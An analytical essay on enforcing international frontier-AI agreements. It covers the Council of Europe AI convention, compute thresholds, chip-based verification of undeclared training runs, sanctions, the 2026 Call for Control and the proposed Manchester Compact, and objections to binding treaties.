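Governments already have the text of a binding AI treaty, but it provides for little enforcement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature that September, but signing only indicates an intention to join. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and binds only the countries that ratify it.

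The convention requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. They must assess risks, give people who suffer harm a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the same duties or address the risks another way.

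The exemptions matter most for frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and study it internally for months before most of the duties applied.

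Each member must report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then regularly. A conference of the members discusses how the convention is working and helps settle disputes, but cannot fine anyone. Each country must also set up its own independent oversight, so citizens would have their best chance of forcing a change at home. Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that a human rights treaty that relies on reporting is likely to have modest effects.

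### What a rule for frontier models would need

Enforcement starts with a rule that both sides can measure. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check. A measurable rule could require approval for any training run above 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's law. As Belfield points out, a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but often learns what a model can do only afterwards.

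This number becomes a poorer guide to danger as training methods improve, so a rule based on test results would track the actual risk more closely. For example, the rule could require developers to add agreed safeguards to any model that can break into a hardened network unaided. But a model may perform better with different software around it, so the two governments would also have to agree on how to run the test.

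Enforcement would also require access, because a developer with 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips could secretly carry out a training run of 10^26 operations using 5% of them. The H100, which many developers used in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would occupy 25,000 chips for almost four months.

Belfield describes a way to detect such a run without seeing what the chips are computing. An auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. If 5% of the chips are secretly in use and all of them would fail the challenge, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Because this works only for chips the auditor knows about, Belfield also suggests a registry that gives each advanced chip its own identity number, with inspections to check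 that nobody has moved or altered the chips.

Both governments would worry about spying. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models, and American inspectors in China might find military work. An international agency could reduce this problem by leaving company inspections to each national regulator and checking how well the regulator does its job. But each government would then have to trust the other's regulator to report problems at a domestic company it wants to succeed.

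Somebody must also judge whether a breach has occurred. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At the meeting, Trump's science adviser repeated the American objection to global governance. The United States also blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, whose authority to judge disputes it had once accepted, and the body stopped working in December 2019.

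Cold War arms control managed without an independent judge. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission where their officials could raise suspected breaches in private. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government denied the violation for years and admitted it only in 1989, after the United States had made the radar an obstacle to further arms agreements.

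That case also points to a sanction that both countries might accept. Neither is likely to pay a fine to a foreign body, but each could reserve the right to suspend its own promises, or refuse further deals, if the other cheated. This needs no court and leaves each country free to act. But like Fir's response to Elm, it punishes one country's racing by having the other race too. It works only while the wronged country can still catch up, so six years of argument would be far too long for AI.

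Chip sanctions, the strongest penalty the United States could impose, would be faster, but China would probably see them as disguised American control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, criticises export controls and "technological blockades". It calls for a safety system centred on the UN, to which the United States objects.

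A more realistic treaty might let each government punish its own companies, as the Montreal Protocol does. The United States, for example, would fine an American developer that skipped an agreed test. The treaty would have to set a minimum penalty, because otherwise governments could be lenient with their own companies.

### The Call for Control and the Manchester Compact

Some governments are trying to move in this direction. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint appeal for stronger oversight. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the official list of 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, because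 both its president and prime minister signed, although another country could have joined overnight.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when a model crosses a danger threshold. No earlier AI summit text described so many of the parts that enforcement needs. But the leaders did not set the threshold or say who would require the tests and what would happen to a company that refused.

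The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, as Stanciuc reported. The signatories, including Germany and Canada, could still require the tests by law for any model sold in their countries. The Netherlands has an unusual advantage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Making exports of these machines depend on safety rules would give the Call real force, but it would start a serious dispute with Washington.

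Britain's proposal could bring in the missing countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026 that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four "guardrails" he wants agreement on. People must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

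| What enforcement needs | Call for Control | Manchester Compact, as proposed | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable rule | Mentions thresholds but sets none | None yet; AISI is to publish standards for discussion | General duties without technical thresholds |
| Access to verify it | Asks companies to give evaluators "sufficient access" | Independent experts can check developers | National oversight bodies |
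| A judge | Asks UN members to explore an institution | None named | No court; members discuss reports and disputes |
| A sanction | None | None | None at international level |
| The United States and China | Neither signed | Both belong to the G20 | The United States signed in 2024; China has not |

The Compact's best feature so far is the promise that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. A specific test with a pass mark would give governments something to accept or reject, whereas they could all agree that developers should test thoroughly and still change nothing. The G20's membership makes the Compact attractive, but because the group works by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could weaken it.

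Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Companies may prefer a single international standard, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could impose a legal duty on at least one frontier developer without anyone else's consent. If Britain waits and the G20 talks fail, it will have lost another year and will have no penalty to impose.

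### The case against binding rules

Opponents of a treaty argue first that it would arrive too late. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a paper on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, warns that negotiations are expensive, bring benefits only much later, and can fail or end in an unworkable text. Governments adopted a follow-up agreement on tobacco smuggling in 2012, but it took six years to come into force. Guterres wants an AI framework within a year, but even a text finished on time would need ratification.

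Governments can move faster when the subject is narrow. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. A treaty can also help before anyone imposes a penalty. Uruguay relied on the tobacco treaty to defend its tobacco controls in a legal dispute, and a country that required AI tests could cite a treaty in the same way if a developer sued.

Binding rules can also drive away the countries that matter most. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall later, plus an extra 30%. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing and so avoided the penalty. An AI treaty with heavy fines might likewise end up with 100 member countries, none of which develops frontier AI. A voluntary text that the United States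 and China both sign could do more good, if it includes steps they would not have taken anyway.

The third objection is that governments may enforce the wrong standard. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention fully obeyed its catch limits, yet the whale population crashed because the limits were too high. Similarly, every AI developer might stay below a computing threshold while new methods make smaller models dangerous. Companies could then cite their compliance as proof of safety, and officials would need another agreement to correct the mistake.

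These objections are strongest against a broad treaty that tries to settle every question about AI. They are weaker against a small agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs and let each other check the declarations. Each government would then know sooner if the other had started to race, though the agreement would not make any model safe. The two governments could review the threshold for declaring a run every six months and lower it if smaller models became dangerous.
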